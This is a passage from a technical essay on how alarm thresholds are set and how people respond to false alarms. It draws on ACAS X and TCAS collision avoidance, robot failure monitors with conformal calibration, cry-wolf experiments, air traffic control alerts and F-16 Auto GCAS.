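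1. At 20 seconds, if the intruder is still coming, an alert has an expected cost of 0.0025 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Silence costs 0.20, so the system should alert.
2. At 20 seconds, if the danger has gone, silence costs nothing.
3. At 30 seconds, an alert costs 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0027. Waiting costs 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.00125.

Waiting costs less than half as much as alerting at once. The one-step rule would have led to an immediate alert, because a 2% risk is about eight times its threshold of 0.0025 / 0.99, or roughly 0.25%. That rule compares alerting now only with never alerting, so it leaves out the option of alerting ten seconds later.

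But waiting is less safe. In 10,000 such encounters, alerting at once results in 10,000 alerts and two near-collisions, whereas waiting results in 1,000 alerts and ten near-collisions. Waiting therefore avoids 1,125 alerts for each additional near-collision. It still scores better because the weights make a near-collision only 400 times as bad as an alert. The system should alert at 30 seconds if that ratio were 2,000, or if a late alert prevented less than about 88% of near-collisions.

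Kochenderfer and colleagues considered a simpler design that estimates the probability of a conflict and alerts when that probability is high enough. They concluded that this design might come close to the best policy but would not always match it.

In simulation, the optimised table tends to alert later. When two level aircraft fly straight at each other, Asmar and Kochenderfer found that ACAS X alerts about five seconds later than TCAS. They also show an encounter in which TCAS alerts too late and the aircraft pass 84 feet apart vertically, while ACAS X separates them by 585 feet. But single encounters can favour either system. The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues includes one in which TCAS prevents a near-collision and an early optimised design does not.

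### Fifteen months of changing the costs

The first set of costs produced a system that was safe but that pilots would probably have hated. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team at Lincoln Laboratory revised the costs nine times in fifteen months. In each round they computed a new table, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed the unacceptable results and changed the costs that seemed to cause them. They estimated safety using millions of encounters generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data, and counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy terminal areas.

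All nine versions had a much lower simulated collision risk than TCAS, so the team worked mostly on the alerts. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite.

The first version also issued 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS. These direct the pilot through the other aircraft's altitude, which may be the safest course but which pilots are reluctant to follow. The team then tuned the costs to limit these advisories to suitable encounters, and the final version issued 53% fewer than TCAS.

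The first three versions also issued more instructions to climb or descend than TCAS, although they issued fewer alerts overall. These instructions disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off. The team raised the penalty for alerts in general and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised speed. The optimiser then replaced many of the climbs and descents with milder advisories.

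In the final version, the risk ratio, counted here in near-collisions, was 59% lower than for TCAS.

| Share of the original near-collision risk | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved: the system failed to prevent it | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Induced: the system caused it | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total as published | 3.60% | 1.48% |

ACAS X halves the induced risk but reduces the unresolved risk even more, so it causes more than half of the near-collisions that remain. The ones it causes would count against it even if its operator did not mind unnecessary alerts.

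The abstract and summary table also give a 59% reduction in alerts, but the detailed discussion of alert rates gives 50%. Reductions at individual terminal areas range from 43% to 67%, so either figure is plausible. Instructions to climb or descend fell by 28%, considerably less than alerts overall.

Much of the improvement came in ordinary flying. More than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures, and about half occur when a flight under air traffic control and one navigating visually pass 500 feet apart vertically. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X never does. These TCAS alerts are nuisance interventions because both crews are doing what they should.

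The recorded encounters may make ACAS X compare better with TCAS than it would in service. They come from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably include few cases in which ACAS X would have alerted but TCAS did not. Holland and colleagues found no new areas of frequent alerts, but they replayed much the same encounters. They also ran small simulations of particular procedures, which could reveal some of the missing cases.

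Some of the penalties therefore come from people's reactions to the results. When analysts saw too many reversals, they raised the penalty for a reversal without first measuring how much harm one does. The team wanted ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric, and they changed the weights until it nearly did. In effect, they started with limits and searched for penalties that would satisfy them, much as one adjusts Lagrange multipliers to satisfy constraints.

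They did not meet every limit. The final version strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS. Holland and colleagues accepted this because ACAS X begins with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS often begins with a climb or descent and relaxes it later. It did this more than 9,200 times in the replayed encounters, while ACAS X did it 14 times. Most pilots might well prefer the milder start, but a strengthened advisory comes when they have less time to respond. The paper does not estimate how many unnecessary climbs would justify one more strengthening, although the cost table must imply a number.

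### Sensor errors and slow pilots

How well a system tuned in a simulator performs may depend on what the simulator leaves out. Stroeve tested this at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. An agent-based simulation represents each aircraft, its sensors, its collision-avoidance software and its pilot separately, then runs the same encounter many times with different random errors. Earlier validation studies mostly ran each encounter once without altimeter errors, then added a random error to the final vertical separation.

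That shortcut fails when a small error changes the advisory. In one encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, the system first advises that pilot to keep descending, then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With sensor errors, it sometimes advises the pilot to descend faster instead, which causes a near-collision. Adding a typical altimeter error of 76 feet to the 1,376-foot separation would not reveal this risk.

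Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 simulated encounters. The table shows how much the estimated probability of a near-collision rises when the altimeter errors are present throughout the simulation.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

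Although the increase is 63%, sensor errors add very little risk in absolute terms when the aircraft make only horizontal turns. The sets also aren't weighted by how common each kind of encounter is, so the percentages can't be combined into a figure for real airspace. As a rough check, applying the largest increase in each column to the totals from Lincoln Laboratory would raise ACAS X from 1.48% to about 2.4% and TCAS from 3.60% to about 3.9%. The ACAS X figure would still be lower, by about 38% instead of 59%. The two studies used different versions and encounters, so this shows only that errors of this size need not reverse the ranking.

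Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simplified error model, which would explain why it loses more than TCAS. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since the study did not retune the system with realistic errors and compare the two versions. Outsiders would find that test hard to run because the published standard for ACAS Xa specifies 362 algorithms but leaves out the decision process and the costs that produced the table.

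Pilot behavior affected the results more than sensors did, and usually more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The standard simulated pilot obeys every advisory after a fixed delay, whereas real pilots may respond late or not at all. In one simulated encounter, ACAS Xa keeps the aircraft 450 feet apart when one pilot ignores its advisories. When the same pilot responds slowly, the system issues a reversal just as the aircraft begins to follow the first advisory, and the aircraft nearly collide. An alert's effectiveness therefore depends on more than the share of pilots who comply.

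The study also shows that guidance meant to keep aircraft apart can stop them from reaching their destinations. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, guides the remote pilot to keep a comfortable distance from other traffic well before any emergency. Stroeve simulated two unmanned aircraft flying at the same speed on courses that converge at 45 degrees, with one remote pilot following the guidance strictly. That pilot's aircraft repeatedly turned away and then back towards its course, and never got past the other. Computer scientists call this a livelock, where processes keep reacting to one another without finishing their tasks. When both pilots followed the guidance, the aircraft pushed each other away and neither reached its destination.

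In other simulated cases the aircraft did get past, after flying between 3.3 and 10.6 kilometres further than planned. The simulations illustrate the problem but do not show how often it would occur. The simulated pilot also contributed to the deadlock by turning back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed, whereas a human might slow down or pass behind. Still, a developer who counted only collisions would give the system a perfect score even if the aircraft never arrived. To avoid this, the optimiser has to penalise extra distance or time as well.

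### Setting a threshold without a model of the hazard

Engineers can model how an airliner climbs and how long a pilot takes to respond, but nobody has an equally good model of how a neural network controlling a robot arm fails. Researchers therefore train a separate model to recognise signs of failure, and set its alarm threshold using recorded runs.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The monitor is a small network that takes the larger model's internal activations as input and produces a failure score as the robot works. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop or a person can take over. Both the controller and the monitor are learned models, so neither has a stated chance of failure that a designer could put directly into the cost rule.

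The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past scores to limit the false-positive rate. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Run the robot until there are n successful runs that the monitor did not train on.
2. Record the highest failure score in each run.
3. Choose the false-positive rate to allow, α.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

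With 19 successful runs and α = 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new task, a moved camera or an updated controller can break this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers could meet a 10% false-alarm target exactly, but would catch only 10% of failures. To limit misses in the same way, the designer would have to calibrate on failed runs, which an operator may be unwilling to collect if a failure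 causes real damage.

A sample of n successful runs cannot guarantee a false-positive rate α below 1 / (n + 1) unless the monitor never alarms. Five runs can guarantee 17% at best, and guaranteeing one in 1,000 requires at least 999. Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes as the run progresses, but it relies on the same assumption.

### How well the robot monitor worked

Gu and colleagues tested the monitor on tasks it had not seen, where the assumption is doubtful. They used three families of robot controller on four simulated benchmarks and one with a real robot arm. On two benchmarks, the share of successful runs without an alarm stayed close to the target level. On the other three it fell below that level, so the monitor interrupted successful runs more often than its setting was supposed to allow. The published curves come from a single random split of the tasks,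 so the size of the shortfall could easily change with another split.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the usual measure of how well the scores distinguish failures from successes, whatever the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On new tasks in simulation, the better version of the monitor averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

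Nearly all of that lead came from one benchmark, SimplerEnv, where the monitor scored 85% and the alternative 71%. Across the other three benchmarks, the two methods' averages differed by less than one percentage point. The figures are means over only three random divisions of the tasks, and the alternative's score on SimplerEnv had a standard deviation of 12 points. The averages support preferring the monitor overall, but an operator with a particular robot couldn't assume it would be the best choice.

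On the real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, for a total of 780 runs. The monitor reached 87% on tasks like those in its training data and 64% on new ones. At 64%, the ranking is so weak that no threshold would serve the operator well, since catching most failures would mean stopping many successful runs. The equal numbers of successes and failures make the ranking easier to measure, but they don't measure the share of alarms that would be correct in use.

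To compare operating points, Gu and colleagues plot detection time against balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Maximising balanced accuracy minimises the sum of the two error rates, which minimises expected harm only if a miss is (1 − b) / b times as bad as a false alarm, where b is the failure rate. On the LIBERO-10 benchmark, one controller fails in about 15% of runs and another in about 46%. Balanced accuracy therefore weights a miss almost six times as heavily as a false alarm for the first controller, but only slightly more heavily for the second. An operator whose robot could damage itself would need to choose another point.

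With one controller, the monitor also flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. It may have recognised a bad start, which would be useful, but it may instead have learned which tasks or starting positions usually end in failure. That would help an operator decide whether to begin, but it would not show that the monitor can detect a mistake in progress.

### When conditions change after calibration

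In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem by comparing failures only with successes on the same task. They also remove an easier clue, elapsed time. In simulation, a run stops when the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues to the time limit, so almost every failure can eventually be identified by its length. On one set of tasks, elapsed time alone caught all the failures with a false-positive rate of about 10%. When the researchers considered only the period before the shortest successful run ended, the AUC for elapsed time fell to exactly 50%. Gu and colleagues made a similar correction in their AUC comparison.

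The streaming monitor keeps most of its network fixed and refits the last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. The pull of its original settings, which the researchers call an anchor, prevents a few unusual outcomes from changing it too much. It also adjusts its threshold, but only after successful runs, since an alarm on a failed run can't be false. The rule is

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (F − 0.1)

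where F is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it stayed silent, and 0.1 is the target false-positive rate. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a silent success lowers it by 0.005. The two movements cancel out when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

This rule's guarantee holds even when conditions change, but it is loose. After N successful runs, the overall false-positive rate is within 21 / N of the target. After 210 successes, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Even after 1,000, the guarantee doesn't limit the rate during a particular bad week.

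In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the robot without giving the monitor any information about the change. The average false-positive rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% across the sets of tasks, close to the 10% target. The researchers also trained their own copy of the earlier monitor and kept its threshold fixed, and its rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%.

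The streaming method did much worse when the lighting and objects changed together, with a false-positive rate of 19% to 37%. The threshold had little chance to adjust because failures were so common. On the tasks used to design the method, the robot failed 78% of the time under these conditions, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 13 successes. Raising the threshold by 0.3 takes at least seven false alarms. An operator would therefore see the most unnecessary stops when the robot was already struggling, and might conclude that the monitor was broken.

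Adjusting after every run would be worse, because it treats correct alarms as false, so a period with many failures raises the threshold until the monitor rarely intervenes. When Jadhav and colleagues tried it on the same tasks, the false-positive rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. With adjustment only after successes, it caught 94%, with a false-positive rate of 8.2%.

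The 94% figure includes any alarm before the end of the run, and failed runs last until the time limit. On the main test tasks, the monitor flagged 48% of failures before the point at which the shortest successful run ended, compared with 39% for the same monitor without updates. Even these alarms may come after the robot has dropped something. Neither robot study measures how often the alarm comes in time to prevent damage, which the operator would need to know to set a safety margin.

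The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the robot fails. Under normal conditions on those tasks, it failed in 17% of runs. At that rate, a monitor with 94% detection and an 8.2% false-positive rate is right in about 70% of its alarms. If failures occurred once in 1,000 runs, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. A 10% target may suit a research robot that often misses its grasp and loses a few seconds when stopped. It would be far too high for a robot that almost never fails, unless stops caused very little disruption or failures were ruinous.

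### Does the preferred setting follow from the results?

Jadhav and colleagues fixed their settings before looking at the test results. Updating the last layer improved the ranking of failures on four of five simulated sets of tasks, by 2 to 5 percentage points of AUC, and made no clear difference on the fifth. On the main set, AUC rose from 70.7% to 73.6%. This gain met the criterion the researchers had set for a one-sided test, but its 95% interval just reached zero.

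The simulations support updating but not the full preferred design. A version without the anchor, which fitted its last layer to the initial runs and then kept updating, scored higher than the full design on four of the five test sets. The evidence for the anchor comes from recordings of real robot arms, where it added about 3 percentage points. That comparison was exploratory because the researchers planned it after seeing the main results. An anchor could plausibly help when there are only a few dozen outcomes to learn from, but this needs another test.

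The real recordings cover 434 runs of four controllers, with 75 to 149 runs each. The researchers replayed them with sudden switches to a different task, which also changed the version of the controller. After a switch, the monitor without updates had an average AUC of about 54%, barely better than chance, while the updated one reached 66%. The two were level for the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor had an AUC of 71%, against 51% for the other. An operator who changed the robot's task every morning might replace the monitor's training data before it became useful.

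Updating also lowers performance when conditions stay the same. On the first real task, before any switch, the updated monitor averaged 56%, compared with 62% for the version without updates and 68% for the researchers' copy of the earlier monitor. The best choice therefore depends on how often conditions change in the operator's own work, which a benchmark can't measure.

The recordings don't provide a real false-positive rate. Each monitor had only five calibration runs, too few to target a 10% rate, so the researchers targeted 50% and reported only how well the scores ranked the runs.

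In all these recordings, the monitor never stopped the robot. If it had, nobody would have known whether the stopped run would have succeeded, and the threshold rule needs those outcomes, partly to identify false alarms. Jadhav and colleagues tested hidden outcomes only by replaying recordings. In service, an operator could let some flagged runs continue to keep the calibration up to date, but only where a failure would do little enough harm to accept.

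## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms

When a robot monitor raises a false alarm, the robot loses a few seconds. If a person has to respond, the false alarm can also change how that person responds to the next alarm, which may be true. The loss assigned to a false alarm in the threshold rule should therefore include the later harm from true alarms that people answer slowly, ignore or, as happened before some accidents, switch off.

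Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, attribute the distinction to Meyer, who expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. False alarms lower the share of alarms that are right, so operators act on them less. Misses lower the share of silences that are right, so operators keep checking the raw data and have less attention for other work. The loss of compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect, the subject of a 1984 book by Breznitz.

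### When people cannot check an alarm

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

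Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Ignoring every alarm is then the right decision 70% of the time, while answering a random 30% of them is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues examined a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students played the operator of a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to send a container back or let it pass. Throughout, the alarm flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were bad so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were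 true. The students practised with feedback and then learned the exact figures.

By the second block of trials, students responded to only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, but to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where 50% or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but few students behaved like the average. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. An average response rate of 50% can therefore include some operators who have stopped responding.

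The threshold rule predicts the sharp rise in these students' responses between 50% and 70%. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for either kind of error, so the best policy was to answer alarms only if more than half were true. Ignoring less reliable alarms also left more time for arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect was therefore partly a sensible response to the payoffs. In a cockpit, where a miss may be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, the same behaviour would be a serious mistake.

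Experiments also differ on how low the share of true alarms must fall before people respond less readily. In a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, participants still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true but were clearly slower at 25%.

Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering operators to respond to every alarm when misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check whether the alarm is correct. Airlines generally do this with TCAS advisories. The order removes the pilot's discretion, but it makes the designer responsible for keeping the consequences of unnecessary manoeuvres tolerable.

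### When people can check

The second experiment gave 80 new students a way to inspect a container before deciding. Inspection always revealed the truth, but it took about eight seconds and kept them from working on the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. Students in that group decided correctly after 98% of alarms, compared with 82% when only 30% were false, because students who trusted the alarm were more likely to obey it without inspecting the container.

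The students completed fewer supply orders in exchange for this accuracy. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 per block, compared with about 75 for students in the first experiment. In this experiment, the false alarms reduced mission performance instead of causing misses.

In the third experiment, with 60 students, slowing each check to about 14 seconds made students check only slightly less often. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment, also with 60 students, had more effect. When 90% of alarms were false, students ignored most of them, although they could still check. At 70%, checking remained the most common response. An operator who tests an alarm system on a quiet day may therefore see staff respond much better than they would under pressure.

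*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every ten-percentage-point fall in the share of alarms that were true, the rate at which people obeyed without checking fell by about 7.4 points. The rate of checking rose by about 5.2 points, though only three articles had data on this. Much of the apparent loss of compliance may therefore be a shift to checking, which protects the operator if there is enough time to check.

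### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), an often cited study of how people respond to false alarms, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 scored trials, 40 of which included such a failure. One group had no warning aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were wrong in 40% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but caught only eight failures.

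The first row below gives d′, a measure of how well people told failures from normal readings. Zero means guessing, and higher is better.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to all failures (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Average response time after a true alarm (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

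Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse on the gauge than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of true alarms, so the harm came mostly from delay and bad decisions about false alarms. They took about 1.3 seconds longer than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. A jet descending at 100 metres a second would drop about 130 metres in that time, although a pilot's delay could be quite different from that of a student using an awkward gauge.

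False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Joystick error early in each trial, before any failure or alarm, averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone one, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, and are worse overall than misses.

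The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. Joystick error did not differ statistically significantly between the two unreliable aids, with about eight students in each group. The false-alarm-prone aid also sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student who looked at the gauge early may simply have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

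Other experiments disagree about Meyer's original division. Manzey and colleagues cite several in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, but their own results support the division. In their first experiment, students rarely intervened after a green light in the three groups where at least 86% of green lights were right, even though the share of false alarms in those groups ranged from 50% to 90%. They caution that the study was not designed to detect such cross-effects. In an experiment by Schuler, 125 participants also adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately. A designer can be fairly confident that false alarms reduce compliance, but much less confident that they reduce reliance.

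Wickens and Dixon synthesized earlier experiments and put the break-even point for an aid at about 70% reliability. An aid below that level tends to leave people worse off than working alone. But a single reliability figure doesn't distinguish between types of error, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) points out that misses and false alarms affect people differently. In the gauge experiment, both unreliable aids were right 60% of the time, but only one was clearly worse than having no aid.

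The reliability figure is even less useful for rare hazards. In the earlier one-in-10,000 example, a monitor that never sounded would be 99.99% reliable. The monitor described there is 99% reliable, but only about 1% of its alarms are true, far below any level at which the students kept responding without a check.

### Air traffic controllers

Controllers who guide aircraft between airports receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar tracks to study 495 of these alerts, of which 45% were false. The false-alert rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. If the cry-wolf effect were strong, controllers at the centres with more false alerts should have ignored more true ones or responded to them later.

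Controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that the controllers responded more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and reports that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more losses of separation between aircraft.

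The controllers could see the traffic on radar, so their situation was closer to the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues than to the first. Watching that traffic was also their main job, and the alert served mostly as a backup. Students in a laboratory have less training than controllers and far less to lose. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true, so an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time could still produce a cry-wolf effect among controllers.

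Chance could also hide a small effect. About 272 of the 495 alerts were true, which would be an average of 54 per centre if there were five centres. If controllers at one centre ignored 2% of true alerts and those at another ignored 6%, they would have ignored about one alert and about three. The study is good evidence that controllers' response doesn't collapse as it did among students who couldn't check, but it can't rule out a rise in misses of a few percentage points. For a hazard that kills people, even that small a rise might be enough to change the best threshold.

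Other counts of ignored alerts can't show whether false alarms lead controllers to ignore true ones. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most of the alerts it examined received no response, but many were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports, and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low, were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance, which would hide the effect.

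People who approve a coding agent's commands, as 1,053 testers did in one study, can usually check a command by reading it before they decide. Whether they do probably depends on how busy they are and how much of the command they understand.

### How a more sensitive threshold can add misses

A designer who accounts for people's behaviour when setting a threshold has to decide what their response to alarms depends on. The simulated reviewer in Turan's study became less reliable with each additional review. But Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) found in *Alarm system management* that the hospital literature most often links staff response to the share of alarms that are informative, and doesn't support the total number of alarms as a direct cause. The example below therefore makes response depend on the share of alarms that are true.

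Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hazardous, and a person who acts on a true alarm always prevents the harm. The designer can choose between two hypothetical settings.

| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that trigger an alarm | 70 | 90 |
| False alarms | 30 | 210 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 70% | 30% |

If D is the share of hazards that trigger an alarm and R is the share of true alarms that people act on, then

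share of hazards missed = 1 − D × R

The sensitive setting raises D from 0.7 to 0.9, so it reduces total misses only if R stays above 78% (0.7 / 0.9) of its value at the strict setting.

| How people respond | Total misses, strict setting | Total misses, sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| They act on every alarm (assumed) | 30 | 10 |
| They match their response to the share that are true (assumed, an idealised version of what Bliss and colleagues found) | 51 | 73 |
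| They respond like the students who couldn't check (Manzey and colleagues) | slightly over 30 | roughly 70 |
| They respond like the students who could check (Manzey and colleagues) | at least 30 | at most 25 |

The last row is a bound because the published averages don't separate ignoring a true alarm from acting on a false one. When 30% of alarms were true, students who could check made the right decision after 95% of alarms. Even if every wrong decision was an ignored true alarm, they ignored only 5 / 30, or 17%, of the true alarms. They would therefore act on at least 75 of the 90 true alarms. At the strict setting, they could act on at most 70, the total number of true alarms.

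Schuler's average gives an intermediate result. The share of true alarms falls by 40 percentage points between the settings, so the share of alarms people obey without checking would fall by about 30 points. If people began by obeying every alarm, total misses would rise from 30 to 37, and the rise would be larger if they began by obeying fewer. This overstates the rise if some of the people who stop obeying start checking instead.

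All these response rates come from experiments with other tasks. Manzey and colleagues changed the base rate, not the threshold, and told the students how often the alarm was right. An operator's staff would have to learn that from experience, which might take many false alarms.

At eight seconds a check, inspecting every alarm would take 40 minutes on the sensitive setting and 13 on the strict one. The extra 27 minutes of checking would prevent at least five misses if people respond like the students who could check. If the operator doesn't have that time, the strict setting may well be safer.

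## Service records: ground-collision avoidance and automatic braking

Fighter pilots have also ignored alarms or switched them off, though they had far more to lose than the students in these experiments. The F-16 received six different ground-collision warning systems before Auto GCAS, according to Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). She told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed with any of them. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

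Burns explained that some pilots had been unable to respond and that others had stopped listening to premature warnings. A flat accident rate doesn't prove that the warnings did nothing, since flying could have become more dangerous. After six attempts without a visible improvement, her team concluded that the next system had to fly the recovery itself and that pilots had to be willing to leave it on.

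### How Auto GCAS picks the moment

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout a flight.

1. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, with a roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull-up.
2. It scans the stored terrain map around that path and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It adds a buffer above the profile.
4. If the predicted path touches the buffered profile, it flies the recovery. Otherwise it does nothing.

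Because the system predicts the recovery rather than the current flight path, it can stay inactive 200 feet above the ground in level flight and still act thousands of feet up in a steep dive. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a first-person account of test flights in 1998, describes a prediction that already accounted for the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's processing delay. An error in any of these would make the takeover too early or too late, and only a thicker buffer would protect against a late one.

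Engineers define "nuisance-free" by the latest point at which a pilot would still choose to recover. In test dives, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before what was probably the last moment when recovery was possible. Accounts of the tests describe this as 1.5 seconds from impact, but a jet that close to the ground in a steep dive couldn't pull out. AFRL set Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain, which is 0.7 to 1.25 seconds after a typical pilot would have pulled up.

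In one of the 1998 demonstrations, the jet was descending at about 900 feet per second. At that rate, it loses 225 feet of altitude in 0.25 seconds and 720 feet in 0.8 seconds. That distance and the terrain buffer are the only allowance for a wrong map, a wrong position or a jet that responds slowly.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* expresses the idea as two conditions. The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal the buffer exactly, and at least one control must stay at its maximum permitted setting until that point. The second condition rules out gentle recoveries, which pilots would consider unnecessary if they could have pulled up later and harder.

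The 1998 system rolled the jet at 180 degrees per second, and Mark Skoog, who directed the tests, warned that pilots would hit their heads on the canopy. During one recovery a data cartridge broke out of its case and flew around the cockpit. Under "do no harm", a recovery should not injure the pilot, break the aircraft or send it out of control, so the designer has to find the hardest manoeuvre that meets those conditions.

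Pilots also insisted on being able to overrule the system, but tests showed that a pilot who pushed the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could add hundreds of feet to the altitude lost. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery but allowed a harder pull. The pilot could still cancel the manoeuvre with a switch or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. A half-conscious pilot is unlikely to do either by accident, but a disoriented pilot might do so on purpose.

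### Flight tests and later adjustments

The 1998 programme included 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres. On one low-level run through desert mountains, the pilot flew at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots with the minimum altitude set to 50 feet, and the system never intervened. When he raised the minimum to 200 feet and flew over a peak, the system gave a brief nudge that the crew compared to a speed bump. The number of interventions for the same jet on similar routes can therefore depend on the minimum altitude the pilot sets.

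AFRL and NASA completed another 103 test flights before handing the software to the aircraft programmes in 2010. Fabara reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in that year's demonstration. Engineers then adjusted the predictions, recovery manoeuvres, altitude buffers and cockpit display to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance interventions.

Unlike a change to the buffer alone, a more accurate prediction can do both, because the designer then needs less buffer for the same risk. Fabara gives no figures for the changes, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

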